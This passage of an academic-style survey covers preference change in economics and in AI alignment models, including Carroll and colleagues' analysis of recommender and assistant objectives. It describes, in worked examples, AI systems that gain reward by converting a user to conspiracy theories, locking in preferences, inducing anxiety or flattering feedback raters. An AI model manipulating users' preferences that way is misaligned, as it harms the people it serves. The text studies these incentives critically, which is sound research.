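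In Bisin and Verdier's model, each parent judges the child's future by the parent's own taste, so the model has no neutral standard for ranking one mix of tastes above another. It also starts from a list of tastes that somebody could pass on. *Striving for Balance in Economics* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2016) describes a broader process in which culture shapes how people perceive and think as well as what they prefer, partly through the categories and narratives they use. Somebody would have to add any new category to Bisin and Verdier's list.

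### Choosing what to value

People sometimes try to change their own values, for example by taking up a religion or deciding to care less about money. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models a person who adopts a worldview that then shapes how she judges her experiences. She evaluates a possible future partly by the worldview she would hold by then and partly by the one she holds now. A trait called mindset flexibility sets the weight on each.

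In the simplest version, λ is the weight on her current worldview, and the value of a new worldview is

(1 − λ) × (how the new worldview rates the resulting life) + λ × (how the current worldview rates that life)

Mira's ratings from the first section show how this works. In January she is a jazz person, who rates jazz 8 and folk 5. If she became a folk person, she would rate folk 9. Staying as she is gives 8 and converting gives 9(1 − λ) + 5λ, or 9 − 4λ, so she converts only if λ is below 0.25. Suppose she could also become an ambient person, who rates ambient 10, although she rates it 3 today. That conversion would give 10 − 7λ, which is better than staying with jazz if λ is below about 0.29. For any λ in that range, it is also better than converting to folk.

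A service that maximises Mira's ratings at the time behaves as if λ were 0, and one that maximises her January ratings behaves as if λ were 1. In the model, however, Mira herself chooses, and her own flexibility determines the weight.

The mathematical appendix by Bernheim and colleagues shows that, under the formula, a person who can adopt any mixture of two worldviews always chooses one of them whole when each suits a different action. In another case, one worldview gives more happiness whatever the person does. As long as she gives some weight to that future outlook, she eventually adopts it, though she may do so gradually, and a less flexible person takes more steps.

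The model fixes the set of available worldviews, a common scale of happiness, and λ. Mira converts to ambient music only because the model treats the 10 she would give it later as more than the 8 she gives jazz now, although the two numbers come from different standpoints.

### A taste that follows the music

A small example shows how much depends on such comparisons. Let x be the share of Mira's free time that she gives to music, and let a be her taste for it, between 0 and 1. Her utility is

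a·ln x + (1 − a)·ln(1 − x)

The best x for a given taste is exactly a. Somebody with a taste of 0.5 wants to spend half her time on music. Now let taste follow behaviour:

a(next) = 0.8a + 0.2x

This is a version of Becker and Murphy's habit equation, with a fading rate of 0.2 and a rescaled stock. Unlike their model, this one has no single lifetime function, because Mira judges each period by the taste she has at the time.

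Suppose her taste is 0.5 and a music service holds x at 0.7. Her taste rises to 0.54, then to 0.572, and the gap keeps shrinking by a fifth each period. Her taste converges to 0.7, where she wants exactly what she is getting. Holding x at 0.3, 0.9 or any other constant share between 0 and 1 would also end in complete satisfaction, so the service cannot use her satisfaction to decide which share to choose.

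An optimiser could instead compare her utility once her taste has settled. This is −0.693 at a share of 0.5, −0.611 at 0.7 and −0.325 at 0.9. It rises towards zero as the share approaches 1 and, because the formula is symmetrical, also as the share approaches 0. The service therefore does best by turning Mira into somebody who wants almost nothing but music or almost none. The gain takes time, because at first she gets more music than she likes. If the service moves her from 0.5 to 0.7, her cumulative utility takes until the ninth period to overtake what it would have been at 0.5.

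The disputed step is the comparison of −0.693 with −0.325. Mira's choices at a given taste reveal only how she ranks the shares while she has that taste. Adding an amount that depends only on a to her utility leaves all of those choices unchanged. Let E be her settled utility at taste a. Subtracting E or 2E from the original formula gives two more utility functions that fit her behaviour equally well.

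| Share of time and settled taste | Original utility | Original minus E | Original minus 2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

An optimiser using the first column of utilities pushes Mira's taste to an extreme. With the second column it has no reason to change her taste, and with the third it keeps her taste at 0.5. Even a complete record of what she chose at each taste would not be enough to tell which column is right. The totals for Mira's year of music in the first section also depended on comparing utilities across tastes, since they counted an ambient lover's 10 as more than a folk lover's 9.

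Someone who defends the comparison needs another kind of evidence. Mira's choices between whole lives would help, if she could foresee how each life would change her. In Becker and Murphy's model, people make such choices. But she would choose according to her tastes at the time, and she might choose differently once she loves ambient music than she would have in January. She could also report how satisfied she is, but someone would have to show that a 10 means the same thing before and after the change.

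### Judging welfare without a fixed yardstick

In 1971, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to avoid such comparisons. He asked whether a person can move from one way of life to another through a series of steps, each of which she considers an improvement by her tastes at that point. If she can, she has a long-run preference for the second way of life.

In the music example this test gives no answer. Once Mira's taste has settled at any share, every other share looks worse to her, so no series of improvements can begin. The test does work if her taste also drifts back towards 0.5, as in a(next) = 0.6a + 0.2x + 0.1. If the service holds x at 0.7, her taste settles at 0.6, and she would prefer less music. At a share of 0.6 her taste settles at 0.55, and she would still prefer less. Repeating these steps leads to 0.5, whether the starting share is above or below it. So whether long-run preferences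 can guide an optimiser depends on whether something in the person resists its influence.

Robert Pollak argued in 1976 that long-run utility functions describe where demand eventually settles and are not valid measures of welfare. His objection is hard to dismiss, because a series of small steps can lead someone to an outcome she would have rejected outright at the start.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a loss because people have adapted to it. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel prove a result about this for an economy in which one good is overpriced. With fixed tastes, people buy less of it. With endogenous preferences and foresight, they also cultivate tastes for other things, since it is sensible to stop wanting what will always be too expensive. Demand falls further, producers make less of the good, and the gap between actual and optimal production grows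 over time. If people later forget that they could have developed differently, they judge the result by their adapted tastes and underestimate what they lost. An observer who knew only those adapted tastes would see nothing wrong, and Albert and Hahnel can identify the loss only because their model measures well-being across all periods and every path of development.

Measuring welfare directly raises related problems. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) ran a laboratory experiment on how people want to divide money and surveyed people about important economic decisions. They found that methods based on choices mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on the options they are offered. Asking people about their happiness and satisfaction did not solve the problem, because the answers leave out part of what matters to their welfare.

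*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes also asking people about their second-order preferences, meaning which preferences they identify with and who they want to become. If Mira says that she is glad to have become a folk lover but wishes she could stop liking ambient music, her answer distinguishes two changes that look the same in her listening data. This evidence is useful, but it does not provide a fixed standard. Bronk and Beckert note that social norms shape second-order preferences too, and a system that can change what Mira likes may also be able to change what she is glad to like.

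### Galbraith, Hayek and wants that producers create

Economists were arguing about these problems well before they had the models. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. We would applaud any effort to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith thought that modern production likewise creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising. He concluded that meeting those wants is less urgent than economists suppose, and that society should spend more on public services.

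Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agrees that most wants are learned but denies that this makes them unimportant. He writes that people learn from others to want almost everything beyond food, shelter and sex, so an argument against learned wants would condemn the whole of culture. Novels had to be written before anyone wanted them, and nobody concludes that poetry is worthless because schools deliberately give pupils a taste for it.

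This is a good reply to the claim that a want matters less because production created it. It does not quite answer the story about the demons, in which satisfying the want also makes it worse. Stigler and Becker's distinction between two kinds of addiction separates the cases. Reading novels builds up a capacity to enjoy them, while taking heroin uses up the capacity for euphoria. The two wants can have the same kind of origin but differ in what happens when someone satisfies them.

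Hayek also argues that although producers as a group influence what people want, no single producer can determine it, because each competes with all the others and consumers also learn from one another. He expects that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset the effect. He concedes that if a producer could "deliberately determine" what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

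Hayek was thinking of catalogues, shop displays and advertisements that everyone could see. A service that chooses most of what a person hears, and can adjust it to her reactions, has more control than a 1950s manufacturer had. It may also choose much of what she sees of other consumers, who were Hayek's main safeguard. Part of the dispute is therefore empirical, since whether such services actually determine anyone's wants has to be measured.

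In 1998, Samuel Bowles widened the question from producers to institutions. He argued that markets and other economic arrangements influence people's preferences, so an economist who takes preferences as given can neither predict nor coherently evaluate the effects of changing those arrangements. Bronk and Beckert quote his view that people have "internalized" their preferences as general reasons for acting. If so, an attitude people acquire in one market can affect how they act in the rest of their lives, and a study of that market alone will miss much of the effect.

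### A welfare theorem for economies run with AI

The first theorem of welfare economics is the standard argument for markets. Under certain conditions, including complete markets and fixed preferences, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for economies in which AI systems act for people and influence them.

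The restated theorem adds several conditions. One is that nobody, human or AI, may manipulate how a person forms her preferences or beliefs unless the manipulator pays for the effect or some institution governs it. If a firm breaks this condition, the proof fails. The outcome may still be efficient, but market clearing no longer shows that it is. Perrier suggests the usual remedies for harm to third parties, such as a tax, liability or regulation.

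To set the right tax, a regulator would need to know how much the manipulation raised or lowered the person's welfare. In the case of Mira's conversion to ambient music, the regulator would have to decide whether her later 10 outweighs her earlier 8. Perrier's model includes a welfare function that settles this, but the theorem gives no method for a regulator to obtain one.

Another result in the paper depends on the same assumption. Perrier considers an AI delegate that chooses for a person using an objective that differs from her true welfare. Under some technical conditions, her welfare loss is at most twice the largest gap between the two. If the delegate's scores are never off by more than 1 point, she loses at most 2 points. The bound is therefore small when the objective is nearly correct, but the proof compares options by a single welfare function, so it gives no guarantee if the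 delegate's choices change the standard by which she judges them.

Perrier's companion paper (2026) concerns the second welfare theorem, under which a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. The paper defines manipulation more exactly. It represents a person by a rule that turns her history into preferences. A "manipulation externality" occurs when somebody else's action alters this rule so that it changes which affordable options she would prefer to her allotted one, and no price, compensation or right covers the change. Changes that come from her own learning or from public information do not count. This definition would distinguish Mira's friends, who play folk music around her, from a service that sets out to retrain her, although it is often hard to tell informing people from steering them.

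The definition also treats a change as benign if it leaves the person preferring nothing else she can afford. Suppose a plan gives Mira music for 0.7 of her free time, and a service trains her taste for music up to 0.7. She is now content with the plan, so the change counts as benign. Perrier means only that prices can still sustain the plan, not that the training was good for her. The paper relies on a "welfare selector", a rule that institutions have to provide, to determine which of an agent's possible preferences should count.

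## Formal models of AI systems whose users' preferences change

Perrier's theorems leave institutions to decide which of a person's possible preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues use the dynamic-reward models mentioned in the first section to work out how a system would behave under eight ways of deciding. In simple examples, each way either rewards influence that seems wrong or stops the system from doing much at all.

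### States, actions and a changing person

AI researchers usually use a Markov decision process to model a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state *s* and the system takes an action *a*. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy has the highest expected total score over the horizon *H*, the number of steps the system takes into account.

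This standard model has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The model's transition function gives the probability that action *a* leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′, given the current s and θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, which can score any step, even one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent how a person today wants a system to treat her after her views have changed.

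θ can change even when a person's preferences do not. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another one, but her tastes are the same. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases as changes in reward, but they point out that current methods of learning from human feedback cannot fully separate preferences from beliefs and moods.

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. A system influences a person if it makes the probabilities of her future cognitive states different from what they would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This includes cases in which the influence is a side effect and not a means to a higher score.

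### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original views at the next step. The two versions of Bob score these actions differently. (The scores for inaction come from another example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

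| Action | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has come to believe them, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he has stopped believing. No policy is optimal for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

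A tracking objective scores each step by Bob's views at that step. If the system sets out to convert him, it loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps. Its total is 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and inaction scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. The system therefore converts Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which does not fit these scores.)

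Someone might object that Bob would score conversion far below −100 if it were really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets original Bob inflate his score to outweigh his later self's, and converted Bob could then do the same in return, without end. The reply is convincing as long as each self can adjust the score it reports. It would fail if someone could measure both selves' welfare on a common scale, but there is no agreed way to do that.

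A snapshot objective scores every step by Bob's views at the start. If he starts with his original views, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers measure his preferences, the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he recovered his original views, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every few months may not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

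They also describe lock-in in a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task she does. Let θ be her liking for carrying onions and 1 − θ her liking for serving soup. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each serving halves it. A player who starts at θ = 0 enjoys only serving, but delivering a single onion would raise θ to 0.5. A robot that optimises her initial preferences would block her from picking up that onion, even when it would raise the team's score, because she might then spend her time on a task that has no value under those preferences. A robot with a tracking objective has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions but only one serving, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy, and the robot could block the plates until she carries onions instead.

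Snapshot objectives can even reward a system for changing the preferences they are based on. Suppose Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than his target. To satisfy his initial preference, the system has to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, which scores 0, the best possible, under his original preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is missing his new target and worrying about it.

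### Eight ways to decide whose scores count

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, including the tracking and snapshot objectives. The table shows all eight applied to the case where Bob starts with his original views.

| Notion | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward (tracking) | Bob as he is at each step | Converted if H is above 2 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converted at any H |
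| Initial reward (snapshot) | Bob as he is at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, counting only the next step | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
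| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Left alone |

Final reward has a sensible motive, since people are often better judges of their lives in hindsight. But it also gives a system an incentive to change the user's preferences. A single conspiracy video earns 100 points because Bob scores it after it has converted him. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to training language models on human feedback, where people judge answers after reading them and flattery or a confident tone can win approval. The comparison is loose because the people who score the answers are often paid annotators rather than the eventual users, so the direct incentive is to influence the annotators.

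Most of the notions that protect Bob fail in other cases. One such case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He does nothing to pursue it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. As a poet, he would dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An assistant that optimises initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one. So does an assistant that optimises natural shifts reward, myopic reward, or, if the designers favour the ambitious Derek, privileged reward. An assistant that optimises real-time reward, which failed with Bob, leaves Derek alone. Carroll and colleagues count pushing Derek into poetry as a failure, though somebody who values achievement above happiness could disagree.

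Another drawback of natural shifts reward is that, although it allows for changes that would have happened anyway, it gives the system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than she would have reached by herself. Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from altering the course of her preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, the system can then only do nothing. The constraint would also rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

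ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) is the paper's own attempt to allow good influence. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the qualifying policies, the system chooses one where any change that helps some of the person's possible selves would hurt others. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may then encourage either career. It cannot act in Bob's case, because any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than inaction by his original standard.

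Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always qualifies. Their conclusion is plausible, but their reason is not quite right, since ParetoUD prefers any policy that is better than inaction for at least one self and worse for none. ParetoUD is cautious because it gives a veto to every self the system could produce. If the system could have turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the conspiracy theorist's objections can block a documentary that the actual Bob would enjoy. A more persuasive system could produce more selves, which makes it harder to satisfy them all.

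These examples show that each notion can fail, but they do not prove that every possible objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution "may not exist". They chose the examples to expose failures, so the examples do not show how often a real system would meet such cases.

### How far ahead the system looks

Designers can sometimes prevent influence by keeping the horizon short. Under the tracking objective, the system left Bob alone over two steps but converted him over three. A system cannot learn to carry out a plan that takes twenty steps if its training covers only ten. A short horizon also leaves less time to make up the points lost by changing someone. Converting Bob scores 110 points less than inaction on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so over H steps it raises the total score only if 90(H − 1) is more than 110.

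Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and an irreversible change from one state to the other. If a person's average score per step can be higher after the change than the best average she could have without it, a tracking objective will reward changing her when the horizon is long enough. Any initial loss becomes negligible when spread over enough steps.

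A system that optimises over a short horizon can fail to account for the harm its influence does. A clickbait headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that counts only today's click will choose that headline, while one that also counts later clicks may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also let a system learn that building an addictive habit increases its reward over several months.

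The right horizon may also be shorter or longer than a range of horizons that give the system an incentive to influence the user. In one of the paper's examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing the user loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each time. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six steps, the totals are 10 and 6. Influence stays ahead through the fifteenth step, when the totals are 19 and 15, and falls behind at the sixteenth. A designer who saw no incentive for influence at five steps or at twenty could easily miss the incentive at horizons in between.

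It is not always clear how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender system always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Engineers keep retraining the prediction model on sessions that the system has shaped, and each round improves its choices for the session as a whole. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same behaviour as explicit long-term planning, even though the system seems to make one decision at a time. The relevant horizon is therefore the longest one built into the measure of success, which could be months if the measure is whether users keep their subscriptions.

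### Can the objective simply include θ?

An engineer could reply that θ is just another part of the state, so the objective is a single fixed function, R(s, θ, a), that scores the same action differently when the person's views differ. This is correct as a point about representation, and Carroll and colleagues prove it for any objective that assigns a score to a whole history. Their construction puts everything that has happened so far, including every past θ, into the state. It gives no reward until the final step, when it awards the score for the entire history. A policy is optimal in this ordinary decision process exactly when it is optimal in the original one. Simpler objectives need less of the history in the state, and a tracking objective needs only the current θ.

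Engineers still have to choose the values of R(s, θ, a). Setting them to the person's own score at each step, which is the natural choice, gives the tracking objective again, and the system converts Bob. Any of the other notions could also be expressed with an enlarged state, so the technique doesn't help engineers choose among them.

The natural choice can even go against a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another of the paper's examples, the system can either influence someone or do nothing, and influencing her changes how she scores the next step.

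| Action | Her score before the change | Her score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influence her | 0 | 20 |

Her earlier and later selves both prefer inaction by 5 points per step, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. But a tracking objective, which scores each step by the preferences she has at that step, favours influencing her. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 under this objective, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. If either self scored all three steps, inaction would score higher, by 15 to 5 for the earlier self and by 75 to 65 for the later one.

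Her earlier and later selves rank the actions in the same order, but the later scores are all 20 points higher. The incentive to influence her comes entirely from those 20 points, which no one could infer from her choices, as in the music example of the previous section. If the scores measure felt happiness, she is happier after the change, and some people would accept the influence for that reason. If they only record what she wants, the system has acted against her wishes at every stage for no gain.

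Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with that of Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes while she is tired. After the nudge she is energised and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of converting Bob, but the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and scores. No rule based only on this structure can treat them differently.

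A richer model could distinguish the two cases, for instance by recording that the conspiracy theories are false or that Diana had asked for help with getting fit. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that engineers could record everything relevant for a system that operates in many settings. Better prediction alone would not be enough, because their model already assumes that the designers know every reward function and exactly how each action would change the person.

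### A hidden but stable preference

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from their behaviour. This idea is formalised as an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant try to maximise the same reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the concept to papers from 2014 and 2016. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows the objective from the start and the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. The human can take the robot's current beliefs into account and choose actions that teach it the objective.

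Uncertainty about the objective gives the robot a reason to observe and ask before it acts, and engineers no longer have to specify the right objective in advance. The method can also handle many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* works with about 10<sup>400</sup>, whereas earlier experiments used around ten reward parameters or fewer.

But an assistant that assumes preferences are stable will misread a user whose preferences it has changed. Suppose it starts out 10% confident that Bob likes conspiracy theories, and that he is four times as likely to click on one if he does. It shows him a few, they convert him, and he clicks on the next three. The assistant's odds that he likes them rise from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%. It is right that Bob likes them now, but because its model doesn't allow his preferences to change, it also concludes that he liked them all along and that showing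 them to him was helpful.

A newer version of the game partly relaxes the assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preference can be different in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so her preferences are exogenous to the assistant. Guarantees that hold under this assumption therefore cover only preference changes that the assistant does not cause, which excludes changes like Bob's conversion.

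Defenders of the approach could say that Bob's stable preference is what he would want if he were better informed and thought more clearly. This preference, a form of privileged reward, would settle Bob's case if his ideal self rejected conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn such a preference, because engineers would have to correct every bias in his feedback or put him into an ideal state of mind to ask him. They also question whether everyone has one. A system that did learn it could still change Bob for the worse by its own standard, as Charlie's assistant did when it made him anxious to get him to drink more.

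### Standards for roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the alignment target for general-purpose assistants. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a narrower system would follow criteria specific to its task.

This proposal can distinguish Bob from Diana because it uses information about roles that the scores leave out. People who hire a personal trainer expect some unwelcome encouragement, but people who use a news service do not expect it to recruit them to a cause. A standard for news services could forbid such recruitment regardless of what Bob later thought of it. Human professionals already work under such standards. A doctor, for example, does not decide whether a treatment was ethical just by asking how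 grateful the patient is.

The harder cases arise within a single role. A good teacher changes what pupils care about, and parents disagree about which changes are welcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such disagreements, and favour negotiated agreements between people with different values over adding up everyone's preferences. But negotiation may fail, and the standards will change as people get used to AI systems and expect different things of them.

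*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to both institutions and AI systems, using detailed representations of norms and roles. Kanwal and Tran object that it describes what a coherent arrangement would look like but doesn't give a way to train or control a system to produce it. Role-based standards face the same problem unless someone can turn "be a good assistant" into something engineers can train for and test.

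### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran do specify mathematical limits. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's own actions from the way designers present choices to her. The system then tries to increase her estimated well-being within five limits, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- Conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values must stay below a set level.
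- When she looks back with the preferences she has at the end, she must not regret too much of what happened.
- The system may move her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Together, these limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The rule about regret doesn't help, because Bob is glad of his conversion once it has happened. But if the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to him increases his factual errors, whereas nudging Diana need not mislead her about anything. A change of taste that involves no false beliefs, such as coming to love ambient music, is harder to handle, and much then depends on the limit on influence.

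That limit compares the person with a baseline, meaning how her preferences would have developed under some reference policy π<sub>0</sub>. At each time *t*, the influence of the system's actual policy π is

Δ(t) = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

Here E is the expected preference state and *d* is a distance measure. The total of Δ(t) over time must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap, δ<sub>max</sub>.

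Suppose Bob's sympathy for conspiracy theories would stay at 10 on a scale of 100 without the system's influence. The system raises it by a point a week for ten weeks, so the weekly gaps are 1, 2, 3, up to 10, for a total of 55. With a budget of 50 for the total and a cap of 5 on each weekly gap, this plan is not allowed. But if the system raises his sympathy by 5 points in the first week and holds it there for the other nine, the total is 50 and the plan is allowed. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far Bob may be from the baseline at any one time. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one week to the next.

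Using expected preferences can also hide influence. If a system is equally likely to push Bob far to the political left or just as far to the right, his expected position stays in the middle, and the formula can give an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing the probabilities of each outcome. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to represent preferences or measure the distance between them, so a more careful version of the formula could avoid it too.

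The choice of baseline is harder to fix because it involves a judgment about values. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing pupils with how they would have developed under a human tutor. In other settings, the baseline might be minimal intervention. They admit that baseline would be a poor standard for someone whose preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination, since it would treat helping her as excessive influence. The size of the budget is also an open choice. With a budget of zero, the limit comes close to constrained real-time reward and is similarly overcautious, while a very large budget permits almost anything.

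### Is a meta-preference another fixed objective?

In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can express a preference about influence only indirectly, through the scores they give to actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one cognitive state to another. Suppose original Bob attaches a penalty of 1,000 points to being converted. Under a tracking objective, conversion then totals 100(H − 2) − 1,000 over H steps, compared with 10H for inaction, so conversion still scores higher over any horizon of 14 steps or more. Adding a meta-preference to the objective as one more score only lengthens the horizon needed to favour conversion, because converted Bob's later satisfaction eventually outweighs the penalty.

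A strict limit cannot be outweighed in this way, which is the advantage of Kanwal and Tran's approach. But it is still fixed, like any other rule that engineers choose beforehand. An objective over whole histories could include a ban on certain kinds of change by giving its lowest score to any history that contains such a change. The limit on influence does not fit directly into such an objective because it compares whole policies, but designers still have to set its baseline, budget and cap before the system can apply it.

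Meta-preferences also change. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Her original request was a meta-preference, meant to bind her later self. If the assistant holds her to it, it is following a snapshot objective at the level of meta-preferences. If it follows her latest instruction about which instructions to follow, it is following a tracking objective, and it could score higher by persuading her to relax her standards. Adding a preference about meta-preferences would raise the same question.

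Such limits can still be useful. A person's views on whether anyone may deceive her probably change more slowly than her taste in music or food, so fixing those views in advance does less harm. A rule against deception also lets many different tastes develop, unlike a list of her favourite songs. Designers can therefore have good reason to fix some rules about influence while letting the content of people's preferences vary.

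The preferences of the person the system serves cannot alone justify those rules, because converted Bob may sincerely approve of what the system did to him. The justification has to come from something the system does not control. It could be the agreement among affected people that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, as long as the same systems have not already shaped what those people will accept.

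## Laboratory experiments on whether choosing changes what people want

The formal models assume that a person's preferences can change. Psychologists have been testing since 1956 whether choosing is enough to change them. They use the term "choice-induced preference change" for when someone likes an option more because she chose it, or less because she rejected it. Their experiments come close to a pure test of Buchanan's claim that wants form in the process of choosing, because the options stay the same and participants have no other people's choices to copy.

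### Brehm's experiment and three explanations

Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked 225 women students to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He then told most of them that they could choose one of two products to keep as payment, although nobody actually kept one. Brehm boxed the product each woman chose and put it with her belongings. Each woman then read short reports on four of the products and rated all eight again.

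When the two products had started with similar ratings and the reports covered other products, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected product's fell by 0.66. The gap between the ratings, which psychologists call the spread, grew by 0.92 points. It grew by 0.62 when the products had started further apart. Another 30 women believed they had received a product without choosing it, and their ratings of it did not change, so a feeling of ownership alone did not seem to explain the result.

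Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when something they know clashes with something they have done. A woman who takes the toaster has given up the radio's good points and accepted the toaster's faults. She can ease the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. It says people often have no clear view of their own tastes and infer them from their behaviour, as they would a stranger's. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a brand of shampoo and concludes that she likes it, having forgotten that she was in a hurry that day.

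A more recent explanation is that people work out what options are worth to them while comparing them. The woman may not have thought about how often she makes toast until she had to decide. In that case, her second rating reflects what she thought of while deciding, and the change in her valuation helped cause her choice.

### How noise can look like a change of preference

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) showed that Brehm's method can produce a spread in ratings even when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose Mira's true liking is 6 for one album and 4 for another, but she rates them carelessly and gives both a 5. An experimenter offers her a choice between them because the ratings match. She picks the one she has liked better all along, and later rates them accurately, at 6 and 4.

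| Album | True liking | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she chooses | 6 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| The one she rejects | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The spread is 2, although Mira's preferences never changed. This can also happen when the second ratings are imperfect. Chen and Risen prove that the average spread is above zero whenever ratings are an unbiased but imperfect measure of stable preferences and those preferences at least partly guide choices. The experimenter labels the albums "chosen" and "rejected" according to Mira's choice, which already contains information about how she will rate them next time.

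Brehm's gift group does not solve the problem, because nobody knows which product those women would have chosen. He also left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. He reported that their ratings, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose, but stable preferences measured with noisy ratings would produce that pattern too.

A similar mistake affected an experiment with four-year-olds. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom found three items that a child liked equally, let the child choose between A and B, and then offered a choice between the rejected item and C. Children who had rejected B took it only 37% of the time, which the experimenters compared with 50%. But a child who prefers A to B could rank the items ABC, ACB or CAB, and C beats B in two of these three equally likely orders. Children whose tastes never changed would therefore take B about a third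 of the time.

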